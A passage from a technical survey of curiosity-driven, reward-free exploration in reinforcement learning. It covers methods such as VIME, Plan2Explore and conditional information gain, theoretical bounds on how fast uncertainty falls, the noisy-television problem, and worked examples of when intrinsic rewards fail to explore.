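Iten and colleagues describe their agent, which has no task reward, as a case of uncertainty sampling, citing Lewis and Catlett's *Heterogeneous Uncertainty Sampling for Supervised Learning* (1994). Both methods seek out what the model is least sure of, but the agent adds up uncertainty along a whole path. It also counts only epistemic uncertainty, whereas a classifier can give a headline a probability of 0.5 simply because the headline is ambiguous. According to Pathak and colleagues, active learning can apply a fixed rule to a pool of data,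 while an exploring agent has to learn a policy that takes it through the environment.

### Rewards before and after the outcome

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first formal computational methods for artificial curiosity. In an early design that Schmidhuber published in 1991, and in one that Deepak Pathak and others published in 2017, the agent predicts the next state, acts, and receives its prediction error as a reward, without estimating in advance what it will learn.

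Sekar and colleagues call this approach retrospective. Suppose the robot wanders into the storeroom and its model makes a prediction error of 5. The policy learns to return to the storeroom, but the model also trains on what the robot saw there, so the error on the next visit may be only 1. The policy may therefore send the robot back for a reward that has mostly disappeared. A room the robot has never entered has produced no reward, so the policy can favour it only if that room resembles others where the error was high.

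*VIME* (2016) rewards a change in belief instead of an error. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible dynamics models and updates it after each observation. Its reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one:

D_KL[ p(θ | data including the new observation) ‖ p(θ | data before it) ]

Another flip of a coin that the agent knows to be fair therefore earns nothing.

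This reward is closely related to Lindley's measure. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) shows that for a learner with exact Bayesian updates, the expected change in belief equals the information gain. For example, an agent might be 90% sure that a switch always turns on a red light and 10% sure that it always turns on a green one. The agent's belief changes by 0.15 bits if the light is red and by 3.32 bits if it is green. The average, weighted by the agent's probabilities, is 0.47 bits, which equals the uncertainty that one press of the switch would remove.

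The agent can compute the 0.47 before it touches the switch, but VIME's reward is one of the other two numbers, depending on the outcome. Caron and colleagues describe VIME as using a one-step information gain inside a model-free learner. The learner adds up these rewards over a trajectory, so the policy can learn to pursue distant information, but only from trajectories the agent has taken.

*Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) introduced MAX, an agent that works out where to explore before it acts. MAX uses an ensemble of dynamics models to predict several possible futures and plans towards those on which the models disagree. In partly random environments that require directed exploration, it was at least ten times as efficient as strong alternatives.

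The disagreement reward that Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2019 can also be computed without observing the outcome. In most of their experiments, however, they trained the policy with a model-free method on trajectories the agent had already completed. They also adjusted the policy directly through the dynamics models, without trial and error, but only over short horizons because they considered long predictions too difficult to learn at the time.

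### Plan2Explore step by step

Plan2Explore combines a reward that can be computed before an action's outcome is observed with a world model that can predict many steps ahead. After a few random episodes, it cycles through training its models, training a policy inside the world model and acting in the real environment.

The world model compresses each camera image, of 64 × 64 pixels, into a list of features. It also keeps a compact internal state and learns to predict the next one from the agent's action. Five small networks each take an internal state and an action, and predict the features of the next image. A round of practice then proceeds as follows:

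1. The agent starts from an internal state that it computes from stored experience.
2. The exploration policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next state, and the disagreement among the five networks gives the reward. This repeats for a fixed number of steps.
3. A further network, the critic, learns to estimate how much disagreement will follow from each imagined state.
4. The agent improves the exploration policy. Since the whole imagined trajectory consists of differentiable functions, it can calculate how a small change in the policy would change the total reward.

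The agent never has to produce images while imagining, so it can predict thousands of trajectories in parallel.

In the storeroom example, some imagined trajectories start at the charging dock and lead by chance to the storeroom, where the five networks disagree. The critic then assigns a higher value to the states along the corridor, and the policy learns to follow the corridor. The real robot makes its first deliberate trip only after this practice. Once the networks have trained on what the robot found, they disagree less about the storeroom, so the reward there falls in the next round of imagined trajectories. The robot does not have to go back to learn that the storeroom is no longer interesting.

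The procedure works only if the world model can represent the storeroom at least roughly, and if imagined trajectories reach it without first drifting back to familiar places.

### Counting the information in a whole trajectory

Like OPAX, Plan2Explore scores each step separately, so it counts information twice if two steps would teach the agent the same thing. Active learning has a similar problem when a learner requests several labels before retraining. Lewis and Gale took each batch of four headlines from both sides of 0.5, so that normally at most half could be exact duplicates. For an agent, the steps between rounds of training form a much larger batch.

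The chain rule of information theory gives the correct total. For a trajectory of T states, the information about the model's parameters w is

I(w; s₁, …, s_T | D) = Σₜ I(w; sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, D)

Each term is the information from step t given the stored data D and the earlier steps. If the agent presses a switch that always does the same thing, the term for a second press is zero. But with neural networks, the agent cannot compute these terms exactly.

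Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, developed an approximation called Conditional Information Gain. It uses the same ensemble as Plan2Explore, but looks at the pattern of disagreement as well as its size. Let δᵢ(t) be the difference between model i's prediction at step t and the average prediction. The overlap between steps j and t, for k models, is

K(j, t) = (1/k) Σᵢ δᵢ(j) · δᵢ(t)

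For a single step, K(t, t) is the ordinary disagreement. The reward is

r(t) = log[ K(t, t) + N − cᵀ (K′ + N·I)⁻¹ c ]

Here N is the total noise variance (which the agent estimates from its past errors), c lists the overlaps of step t with the earlier steps, K′ contains the overlaps among those earlier steps, and I is the identity matrix. The subtracted term is the part of the disagreement that the earlier steps account for.

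Take again the corridor where five models predict 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 cans, with a disagreement of 8. The noise variance is 1, and the robot can then visit one of two further corridors:

| Next corridor | Predictions of models 1 to 5 | Disagreement | Overlap with first corridor | CIG reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 8 | 8 | 0.64 |
| B | 4, 10, 6, 2, 8 | 8 | 0 | 2.20 |

Plan2Explore's reward is the same for corridors A and B. But the models disagree about corridor A in the same pattern as they do about the first corridor, so a count in the first corridor would already show which models are likely to be right. A reward that accounts for this overlap is lower for A, though still above zero because a single count is noisy and a second one helps a little. Corridor B has no overlap with the first corridor, so its reward is just as high as the first corridor's was.

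Taken literally, an ensemble of five models does not justify the full reward for B, because a count that identified the right model would settle every other question too. Joseph and colleagues found that this is a serious problem with image features. A single observation can have over a thousand of them, enough to use up all the possible disagreement among five models and leave later steps with no reward. They therefore summarise the overlap between two steps in one number, K(j, t), instead of comparing every pair of features. This misses some correlations, and the total is no longer a strict upper bound on the information gain. But without this simplification, exploration stalled early in training in a maze task with a four-legged robot.

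CIG scored highest overall in a comparison with six other intrinsic rewards on twelve tasks. All the agents used the same type of world model and received no task reward. In a grid world with seven rooms in a row, the CIG agent reached the goal about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. CIG's largest lead was in a task with a robot arm and three cubes, where many consecutive steps move only the arm and so give the agent much the same information.

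Where steps overlapped less, CIG had little or no advantage. Plan2Explore covered a simple tabletop scene with a drawer, a window, a block and two buttons faster than CIG did. In a maze with blocked doors and hidden keys, an agent that sought out rarely visited states succeeded about twice as often as CIG.

In the maze with the four-legged robot, removing the correction for overlap slowed exploration but did not stop it. The correction applies only within imagined trajectories of 15 steps, while the agent takes 100 real steps between rounds of training, so a policy can still earn the full reward for returning to the same uncertain place later.

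## What has been proved about how fast uncertainty falls

An agent that always seeks uncertainty may still learn slowly, for example if the model it uses to plan its route is wrong. Researchers have asked how many episodes such an agent needs before little uncertainty remains anywhere it can reach. The answers are firmest for environments with a finite number of states. In continuous environments, they depend on assumptions that Gaussian processes can satisfy but neural networks mostly cannot.

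### Finite environments

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studied a strict form of unsupervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent cannot act again once it has finished exploring. The environment has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps. After exploring, the agent is given a reward function worth at most 1 point per step and computes a policy from its records. It succeeds if the policy's expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The same records must work for every reward function, even one that an adversary chooses after the exploration. This matters in practice because designers often handcraft the reward and may end up training an agent for several versions in turn, as *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) notes.

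The algorithm has four steps:

1. For every state and every step of the episode, the agent gives itself a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and learns policies that get there.
2. It picks policies at random from this collection, follows them and records the results.
3. It counts how often each action led from one state to another, and so estimates the transition probabilities.
4. For each reward function that someone names, it plans with these estimates.

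Some states are so hard to reach that the agent could never collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues show that the agent can ignore a state at a given step if every policy has a probability below δ = ε/(2SH²) of reaching it at that step. There are SH combinations of state and step, and reaching one of them affects at most H points of reward, so ignoring these states affects expected reward by at most SH × H × δ = ε/2.

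The number of episodes needed, or *sample complexity*, is at most of order H⁵S²A/ε² once ε is below about 1/(S²H²). For larger ε, a further term of order S⁴AH⁷/ε dominates. No algorithm can give the same guarantee with fewer than order S²AH²/ε² episodes. When the agent knows the reward from the start, order SAH²/ε² is enough, so preparing for every task takes at least about S times as many episodes. In an office with 100 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, reaching ε = 0.1 would take about 4 million episodes for one known reward and at least 400 million for all rewards, ignoring constants and logarithms.

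The extra factor arises because an agent with a known reward only has to estimate the average value of each action's outcome. If the reward may later fall on any set of states, the agent has to estimate the probability of each of the S possible next states.

The upper and lower bounds already agree on S, A and ε, so a better algorithm can improve the leading term only in its dependence on H. These bounds are of little use when S is huge, as with camera images. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) covers environments that the agent can describe with a limited number of features. The agent computes its own "exploration-driven reward" in every episode, so it is closer to a purely curious agent than one that practises reaching each state separately.

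### Continuous states in discrete time

A robot arm never returns to exactly the same position, so its agent cannot measure uncertainty by counting visits. The agent needs an assumption about how much an observation in one place reveals about others. In a Gaussian process, this assumption is the *kernel*, which specifies how strongly the dynamics at two inputs are related.

Sukhija and colleagues used this to prove a guarantee for OPAX, which seeks the logarithmic form of information gain. OPAX plans optimistically. At each imagined step it chooses an action and, from the outcomes that are plausible under its model, the one that leads to the most information. If the can-collecting robot is unsure whether a door will open and knows nothing about the room behind it, OPAX plans as if the door will open. When the robot tries the door, it either gets into the room or learns something about the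 door.

After N episodes of T steps each, with high probability,

max over policies of E[ max over steps of ½ Σⱼ σⱼ² ] ≤ order of β T^(3/2) √(γ/N)

The left side is the largest squared uncertainty expected at a single step under any policy, summed over the components j of the state. On the right, β is the factor by which the model's uncertainty estimate must be multiplied to cover the model's error, and γ is the most information that N episodes could provide under the chosen kernel. Since β is of order √γ, the bound falls as γ/√N for a fixed T. Because the bound is on squared uncertainty, σ itself might fall only with the fourth root of N.

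The result assumes Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere. Sukhija and colleagues also allow other noise with similarly thin tails, but then β in the bound becomes β^T, because two trajectories that start slightly apart can separate exponentially. For γ = log N, T = 10 and N = one million episodes, the bound without its T^(3/2) factor is about 0.014 for Gaussian noise and about 1,900 for the other noise. Both bounds still go to zero as N grows.

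On a simulated pendulum, uncertainty fell faster with active exploration than with random actions, both for Gaussian processes and for ensembles of neural networks. It was measured at states and actions sampled from those the pendulum can reach. The optimistic planner did no better than simpler ones with Gaussian processes and slightly better with ensembles. The ensemble result is encouraging but limited, because the measure of uncertainty came from the models themselves.

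### Continuous time

COMBRL, the algorithm of Iten and colleagues, drops the optimistic choice of outcomes and plans with a single plausible model. Their Theorem 2 covers the purely curious case, where the weight on curiosity goes to infinity:

max over policies π of ∫₀ᵀ ‖σ(x(s), π(x(s)))‖ ds ≤ order of √(I³/N)

Here T is the length of an episode in seconds, x(s) is the state at time s, π(x(s)) is the action the policy takes in that state, and σ is the model's uncertainty after about N episodes. The integral adds up the uncertainty along the policy's path in the real environment, so the left side is the most uncertainty that any policy could still accumulate in one episode.

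The *model complexity* I describes how hard the dynamics are to learn. To define it, one imagines the sequence of N policies that meets the most squared uncertainty in total, with the model learning from each episode before the next one begins:

I = max over π₁, …, π_N of Σₙ ∫₀ᵀ ‖σₙ₋₁(xₙ(t), πₙ(xₙ(t)))‖² dt

If every episode teaches the model a lot about the places the agent might visit next, this total grows slowly. The proof links it to the remaining uncertainty as follows:

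1. Uncertainty never rises, so the amount a policy could find at the end is at most the average of what the best policy could have found in each episode.
2. The agent may miss the best policy because it plans in a model. The resulting error in its predictions is at most C times the uncertainty along the path, for some factor C. Moving from the real environment to the model and back again shows that the best policy could have met at most (1 + C)² times as much uncertainty as the agent did. If C is 0.5 and the agent met an uncertainty of 2, no policy could have met more than 4.5.
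3. The average of N amounts is at most the square root of their average square. Since I limits the sum of the squares, the agent met on average at most order √(I/N).
4. C is proportional to β, and β² is of order I. The factor (1 + C)² therefore contributes another I, and I × √(I/N) = √(I³/N).

If all constants are 1 and I is the natural logarithm of N, the bound falls like this:

| Episodes N | I = log N | √(I³/N) |
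|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.05 |

The bound approaches zero only if I grows more slowly than the cube root of N. If I equals the cube root of N, the bound stays at 1 however long the agent explores. If I equals the square root of N, the bound grows with more exploration and reaches 10 after 10,000 episodes.

How fast I grows depends on the kernel. *Efficient Exploration in Continuous-time Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Treven, Hübotter and colleagues, 2023) lists the rates at which the maximum information gain γ grows, and with suitable measurements I grows no faster than γ + log N. With d inputs (state and action components together), γ is of order d log N for a linear kernel, which is the easy case the table describes. For the RBF kernel, a common choice for smooth functions, γ is of order (log N)^(d+1). Iten and colleagues used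 this kernel for a pendulum with three state components and one action, which gives (log N)⁵. With constants of 1, the bound drops below 1 only after about 10²⁷ episodes. Yet in their experiments, which included a task reward, agents learned to swing the pendulum up within 12 episodes. For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, the guarantee requires a smoothness parameter ν greater than d. The common values of 1.5 and 2.5 are too low for a pendulum with four inputs.

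The constants are also large. C contains the factor e^(L(1+L_π)T), where L and L_π limit how sharply the dynamics and the policy, respectively, respond to a change in their inputs. If L(1 + L_π) is 1 per second and an episode lasts T = 10 seconds, this factor is about 22,000, and the bound contains its square. The theorem therefore describes the long-run trend but is almost useless for deciding how many episodes to run.

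Iten and colleagues do not prove a matching lower bound, so the true rate may be better. Such a bound exists for a related problem with a task reward, where the agent can act only at random moments and the environment changes smoothly over time. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-Time Episodic MDPs with Poisson Decision Epochs* (Guo, Iverson and colleagues, 2026) proves that the agent's average shortfall per episode falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of episodes, and that no algorithm can do better in general. In the standard discrete-time problem, the shortfall falls in inverse proportion to the square root.

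### When the agent takes measurements

If a continuous-time agent takes m evenly spaced measurements in an episode, the proof must include an error term of order 1/m, because uncertainty may be higher between two measurements than at either one.

If the agent takes 10 measurements in every episode, each error is 1/10, and the errors add up to 1,000 after 10,000 episodes. The sum keeps growing in proportion to N, so the limit on I is too weak to make the bound shrink. If the agent instead takes n measurements in episode n, the errors are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and they add up to only 9.8. Treven and colleagues use this schedule to keep I small. With a fixed number of measurements the guarantee is lost, but learning can still work, and most of the experiments by Iten and colleagues used a fixed rate successfully.

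The growing schedule requires many measurements. With n measurements in episode n, the 10,000 episodes in the table need about 50 million measurements, and the million episodes need about 500 billion. *Instance-Dependent Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) treats episodes and measurements as separate resources, which designers can weight as they like.

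One measurement per episode would be enough if the agent took it at the most uncertain moment, but it cannot know that moment in advance. Treven and colleagues propose an approximation in which the agent divides the episode into short intervals, measures its state at the start of each, simulates the interval in its model and measures again when the simulated uncertainty peaks. For the RBF kernel, the number of measurements per episode then grows only as a power of log n. In their experiments, which gave the agent a task, a simplified version of this approach did better than the same number of evenly spaced measurements. The largest difference was on a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm, where the average cost was about 24, compared with 315 for evenly spaced measurements, although the latter results varied enormously between runs.

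### Which assumptions hold for neural networks

Iten and colleagues state Theorem 2 for any model with the right properties, but their detailed proof is for Gaussian processes. Besides well-behaved measurement noise, it relies on four assumptions:

| Assumption | Gaussian process | Ensemble of neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth dynamics | depends on the environment | depends on the environment |
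| Calibrated uncertainty | proved, if the kernel suits the dynamics | no guarantee |
| Uncertainty never rises | true for a fixed kernel | no guarantee |
| Exact policy optimisation | only approximate in practice | only approximate in practice |

*Smooth dynamics* means that a small change in the state or action changes the motion by at most a fixed multiple of that change. This holds for a robot that rolls freely but may fail when the robot hits a wall.

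Calibration is the most serious problem for neural networks. Treven and colleagues call accurate uncertainty estimation for Bayesian neural networks an open research problem. Designers can recalibrate a network by comparing its predicted uncertainty with its errors on test data, but neither recalibration nor a larger β helps where all members of an ensemble make the same wrong prediction.

For a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, the variance depends only on where the agent has taken measurements, and another measurement can never increase it. Retraining neural networks on new data, however, can make their predictions diverge at a point where they used to match. A Gaussian process's variance can also rise if its designers re-estimate the kernel during exploration, as Iten and colleagues did in their experiments.

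The proof also assumes that the agent finds the policy with the highest total uncertainty in its model. In practice, the agent searches by sampling sequences of actions or by training a policy network, and either method can return a worse policy.

### From low uncertainty to good plans

Step 2 of the proof also explains why a curious agent's model is useful for a task that nobody had specified during exploration. Let J be the total reward of a policy in the real environment and Ĵ its predicted total in the model. For any policy,

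|J − Ĵ| ≤ C × (uncertainty along the policy's path)

Exploration makes the right side small for every policy at once. Suppose it is at most 0.5. The model's estimate for the best policy on the new task could be up to 0.5 too low, and its estimate for the policy the agent chooses could be up to 0.5 too high. Since the agent chooses the policy with the highest estimate, its choice is at most 1 point worse than the best policy. Jin and colleagues use the same argument for finite environments and also allow for imperfect planning.

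Sukhija and colleagues also prove guarantees for OPAX's zero-shot performance. Knowing only the parts of the environment that matter for one task would not be enough, because a model with large errors elsewhere could make a bad policy look excellent.

In continuous environments, the argument requires the new task reward to be smooth too. A reward of 100 for crossing a finish line is not smooth, because an arbitrarily small error in the predicted position can decide whether the agent receives it. Many sparse rewards have this form, so the guarantee does not apply to some of the tasks that curiosity was meant to help with. The result for finite environments does not require a smooth reward.

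### What the bounds leave out

All these results are stated in terms of the number of episodes, and some also in terms of the number of measurements, but none accounts for damage the agent causes. An episode in which a robot knocks over a shelf counts the same as one in which it drives down an empty corridor, and if the model's predictions of how shelves fall are uncertain, the first may lower the bound faster. The later task reward does not change this, because the guarantees apply to the policy the agent computes after exploring, not to its behaviour while exploring.

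The proofs also assume that the agent is reset at the start of every episode. Irreversible steps are therefore nearly harmless, since they affect at most the rest of the episode. In the environments that Jin and colleagues use to prove their lower bound, every episode ends in a state that the agent cannot leave, but the agent begins the next episode in a different state.

A robot in a real office may not return to its original starting point between episodes. Suppose it enters the storeroom and the door locks behind it. Every later episode then begins in the storeroom, so no policy can find more uncertainty than the storeroom contains. That maximum can fall to zero, as the theorems guarantee, while the robot knows almost nothing about the rest of the building.

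## When the agent is drawn to noise or misses what it could learn

A purely curious agent can waste time on something random, or miss an observation it will never have another chance to make. Researchers call the first failure the *noisy television* problem, because an agent that seeks surprise might stop exploring to watch static on a screen. Rewarding epistemic uncertainty avoids this in principle, but estimates of that uncertainty can take a long time to settle. The second failure can occur even if the agent's uncertainty estimates are exact, because some rewards favour actions from which it learns less.

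### A coin that never becomes predictable

Suppose the can-collecting robot finds a machine that flips a fair coin and shows 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 on every flip. If the reward is squared prediction error, the robot earns 0.25 per flip forever.

In an ensemble, each model estimates the average from its own random sample of the n flips so far. The variance between these estimates is roughly 0.25/n, so the reward fades:

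| Flips seen | Squared error | Disagreement | Total reward from error | Total reward from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 25 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.000025 | 2,500 | 2.4 |

Disagreement may still fade too slowly when there is a lot of noise. A screen with 200 pixels that each switch on or off at random produces a disagreement of about 50/n after n viewings. If a learnable room next door produces a disagreement of 1, the robot will prefer the screen for about the first 50 viewings.

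Some things are too hard to learn even though they aren't random. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys, whose movements are very hard to predict. An agent that seeks prediction error could get stuck on the keys just as it would on the coin. If the agent seeks disagreement within an ensemble instead, the models might all settle on the same poor prediction, and the agent would move on without learning how the keys move.

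### Tests with noisy environments

In 2019, Pathak and colleagues compared disagreement with prediction error in three noisy settings. The simplest used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error still gave a higher reward for the 1s no matter how many of them the agent had seen. Disagreement fell almost to zero for both digits.

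They also used a maze with a television that showed a random image whenever the agent pressed a button on the remote. An earlier remedy was to predict only the image features that the agent can influence, but this fails when the agent itself sets off the noise. Disagreement and prediction error did about equally well without the television, but disagreement did better with it. These agents also received a task reward for reaching a goal, so they were not purely curious. In Atari games that repeated the agent's previous action half the time, disagreement again did better, although it started more slowly in Pong.

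A later test was less favourable. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, simulated a car in a valley and gave it an extra control that froze the car and replaced its sensor readings with random numbers. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the car visited. With disagreement as the intrinsic reward, the car visited 91% of the bins without the extra control and 61% with it. A version of prediction error fell from 91% to 13%. Any agent that tried the control would lose some coverage, because the car could not move in the meantime. (The valley also contained three task rewards at random locations.)

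### Rewarding improvement instead of error

Another remedy is to reward *learning progress*, the improvement in the agent's predictions. Once the model predicts 0.5 for the coin, the agent earns no reward from it on average, because the expected error is 0.25 before and after each update. Schmidhuber proposed a reward of this kind in 1991, measured as the error on an observation before a training step minus the error on the same observation afterwards.

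Hou and colleagues developed a less noisy version, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). A second network learns what error the previous version of the dynamics model would be expected to make. The reward is

r = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

Under assumptions that include Gaussian noise, the reward is provably at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and it is zero exactly when the gain is zero. But a larger reward doesn't necessarily mean a larger gain. The expectation matters because comparing two errors on a single observation can give a negative result by chance, even when the model has learned something.

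In the valley, LPM's coverage fell from 77% to 67% with noise added. LPM was less sensitive to noise than the disagreement method was, but it explored less when there was no noise. Its lead with noise was small compared with the variation between the five runs. In a three-room maze with no task reward and a wall of flickering pixels, LPM reached 1,434 of 2,176 places, more than any other method tested.

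Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from the total improvement in the model's predictions for everything the agent has seen. Suppose the error for one transition falls from 5 to 3, then to 2 and finally to 1. The improvements are 2, 1 and 1, which add up to the first error minus the last, or 4. The agent knows the first error when it visits the transition, but not the last. A second network, the critic, therefore learns to predict the last error from those that remain after each update. The reward is

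r = current error − predicted final error

Raw prediction error is the special case in which the agent assumes the final error will be zero. In Schmidhuber's version of learning progress, the agent assumes a single update is enough to reach the final error.

Their test used a grid of 30 × 30 cells. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 binary pixels, while cells in the other half showed a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the models' average errors on the learnable half were as follows:

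| Intrinsic reward | Error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Novelty of the pixels (RND) | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Novelty of the position (RND) | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level | 1.74 |

Random Network Distillation (RND) rewards the agent for inputs on which one network has not yet learned to imitate another with fixed random weights. It did well when given the agent's position and badly when given the pixels, which were new every time in the noisy half. A model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent that sought prediction error had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. The agent rewarded for one-step learning progress did worse than one that moved at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the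 reward's reliance on a single noisy sample.

The critic's estimate also includes errors that the model is too small to remove, so the agent would leave the bunch of keys alone. This saves time, but it limits the agent's curiosity to what its current model can learn. The evidence comes from a single grid world. Bhaskara and Wang left out ensembles because they compared only rewards that need one world model.

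The count-based estimate that Furutanpey and Dustdar use is, up to a constant, tanh²(1/√(N + 1)) after N tries of an action in a given situation. It starts at 0.58 and falls to about 0.01 after 99 tries, whatever the agent observed on those tries. Their agent incurs no penalty for noise when the next few steps seem likely to yield new information. In their world of randomly moving butterflies, it caught 3.47 butterflies per episode, compared with 2.29 for a random walker and 1.72 for an agent that sought disagreement. In the maze, the agent that sought disagreement did better, with a peak success rate of 100% compared with 79%.

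The butterfly result is weak evidence that counting can distinguish noise from what an agent can learn, because the designers chose what to count. They counted combinations of the agent's own state, its action and the number of butterflies left. Random flight therefore never looks new to the agent, while every catch starts a new set of counts.

### Information about laws and about the current state

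Even an exact measure of information gain can reward an agent forever, depending on what the information is about. Belikov gives the example of a fair die. Before the agent looks at a throw, all six faces are equally likely, so looking provides ln 6 nats, or about 2.58 bits. The next throw makes the die's state unknown again. An agent that seeks information about the current hidden state of the world can therefore keep throwing the die and earn the full reward each time.

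As an agent keeps throwing a die, it eventually has almost nothing left to learn about the die's fixed properties. If it starts with all possible biases equally likely, its hundredth throw of a fair die provides only about 0.03 bits of information about the bias. Ensemble disagreement and the information gain from which Sekar and colleagues derived it both concern the parameters of the dynamics model, which describe fixed properties like this one. In principle, an agent with either reward therefore stops seeking out the die.

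A world model also estimates the current hidden state, so designers could reward changes in that estimate instead. This might suit a robot that tracks people moving around an office, but it would also make the die endlessly rewarding. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and doubts that changes to the agent alone can prevent it. He proposes an environment in which actions use up energy, so that the agent has to leave the toy to recharge. Belikov says all information-based rewards have this problem, but that seems too broad, since the die example contains only a finite amount of information about laws that stay fixed.

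### A criterion for exploration

An agent that ignores noise can still miss the most informative action. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proposes comparing how much different policies can learn by checking whether the records from one policy could replace the records from another.

In their terms, a *world* is one possible way for the environment to respond to actions, and the agent does not know which world it is in. A policy that runs for a fixed number of steps produces a history of actions and observations. A *decoder* is a rule, possibly with some randomness, that turns this history into an imitation of the history another policy would have produced from the same starting point. The decoder must work in every possible world without knowing which one is real. Its error is

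δ(E, T) = min over decoders of [ max over worlds of the distance between the imitation and T ]

Here E is the distribution of the collected history in each world, and T is the distribution of the history to imitate. (Strictly, the minimum is a limit that decoders can approach.) The distance is 0 if the imitation and the target have the same distribution and 1 if their distributions do not overlap.

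A policy is at least as good as another if, by collecting enough data, it can bring this error arbitrarily close to zero for every finite history of the other policy. If the reverse is not true, it *strictly dominates* the other policy. A policy that is at least as good as all others explores completely.

If someone uses the history to choose between options worth from 0 to 1, replacing the target with its imitation lowers the best expected result by at most the error, δ. The imitation begins at the original starting point, so the criterion also counts opportunities that the agent has already lost. For example, the records of a robot locked in the storeroom cannot replace a tour of the building.

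### The alarm

The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses between two permanent modes. *Inspection* reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves a display switched off. *Play* keeps the display on but does not reveal this. In play mode, the agent's buttons determine a digit on the display, and a fair coin determines its colour. The agent knows these rules from the start and can hear the alarm in both modes.

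An agent that inspects explores completely, because its records contain the answer and everything it has heard from the alarm, and a decoder can generate the display's output from the known rules. An agent that plays lacks the answer and cannot infer it from silence, because any finite silence is consistent with both a later alarm and no alarm at all. A decoder must give the same answer in both cases, so its error is at least ½ in one of them. If the agent inspects with probability s, the error is exactly (1 − s)/2.

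Three common kinds of reward nevertheless favour play:

- **Counts.** An observation that has occurred N times before earns 1/√(N + 1). After inspection, almost every observation is the same, so the reward soon becomes small. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that inspects can earn at most 202, while one that plays can earn at least 278. For any horizon of 64 steps or more, every optimal policy skips inspection.
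- **Prediction error.** The colour of the display is worth one bit of surprise each time, although there is nothing to learn from it. Every optimal policy skips inspection at every discount factor between 0 and 1.
- **Empowerment.** This reward measures how much the agent's actions can influence a later observation. Control over the digit is worth one bit whenever the display is on, and nothing after inspection.

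Rewards for visiting states evenly can fail similarly. In another example by Viteri and colleagues, the agent always prefers a button that sends it to one of two states at random over a button that reveals how the environment works.

Information gain pays nothing for the display, because the display behaves the same way in every possible world. To calculate it, Viteri and colleagues assume a probability of ½ that the alarm never rings, ¼ that it rings at the first opportunity, ⅛ at the second, and so on. The total expected rewards are then:

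| Discount factor | Inspection | Play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.68 bits | 1.27 bits |
| 0.99 | 1.96 bits | 1.91 bits |
| 1 (no discount) | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Inspection scores highest at every discount factor below 1. Without a discount, all policies score the same, because the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and removes all of it on average just by listening. An optimal policy may therefore skip inspection, in which case its error stays at ½.

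The tie is more serious if one cares about the worst case rather than the average. After ten silent opportunities, an agent that plays puts the chance of a later ring at 1 in 1,025. Someone who trusts the agent's initial probabilities would see little wrong with that. The criterion is stricter because, however long the agent listens, the alarm has yet to ring in some worlds.

### Three bits for the price of four

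In the second example, the agent has to learn four independent bits, so there are sixteen possible worlds. One button reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them, one after another, and never the fourth. The agent can choose between the buttons only once.

The total reward, without a discount, depends on how one measures the change in the agent's beliefs:

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
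|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change in probabilities (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change in probabilities | 1.88 | 3 |
| Squared change in their square roots (Hellinger) | 1.50 | 1.76 |

Rewarding the absolute change in probabilities can favor several small steps over one big step that reveals more. Each of the 16 possible worlds starts with a probability of 1/16. If the agent learns everything at once, one probability rises by 15/16 and the other fifteen fall by 1/16 each, for a total change of 1.88. Learning one bit rules out half of the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the rest, which always gives a total change of 1. Three such steps therefore earn 3, although they reveal only three bits instead of four.

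An agent using the absolute or Hellinger reward, both from work on knowledge-seeking agents, chooses the three bits at any discount factor from 0.9 to 1. Yet in the alarm example, it chooses inspection under either reward, even without a discount, when the options tie on information gain.

Ensemble disagreement can make the same mistake. Suppose the ensemble has sixteen models, one for each world, and each model uses a separate output for every possible observation. Their disagreement is 0.94 for the first button and 0.5 for each of the second button's three bits, a total of 1.5, so the agent chooses the second button. If the models instead represent each bit as one number, disagreement is 1 for the first button and 0.75 for the second, and the agent chooses correctly. Under either encoding, information gain is 4 bits for the first button and 3 for the second.

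### When information gain is enough

Viteri and colleagues prove that information gain works when the number of possible worlds is finite. Their theorem covers a family of rewards of the form

J(π) = lim E[Ψ(βₜ)] − Ψ(α)

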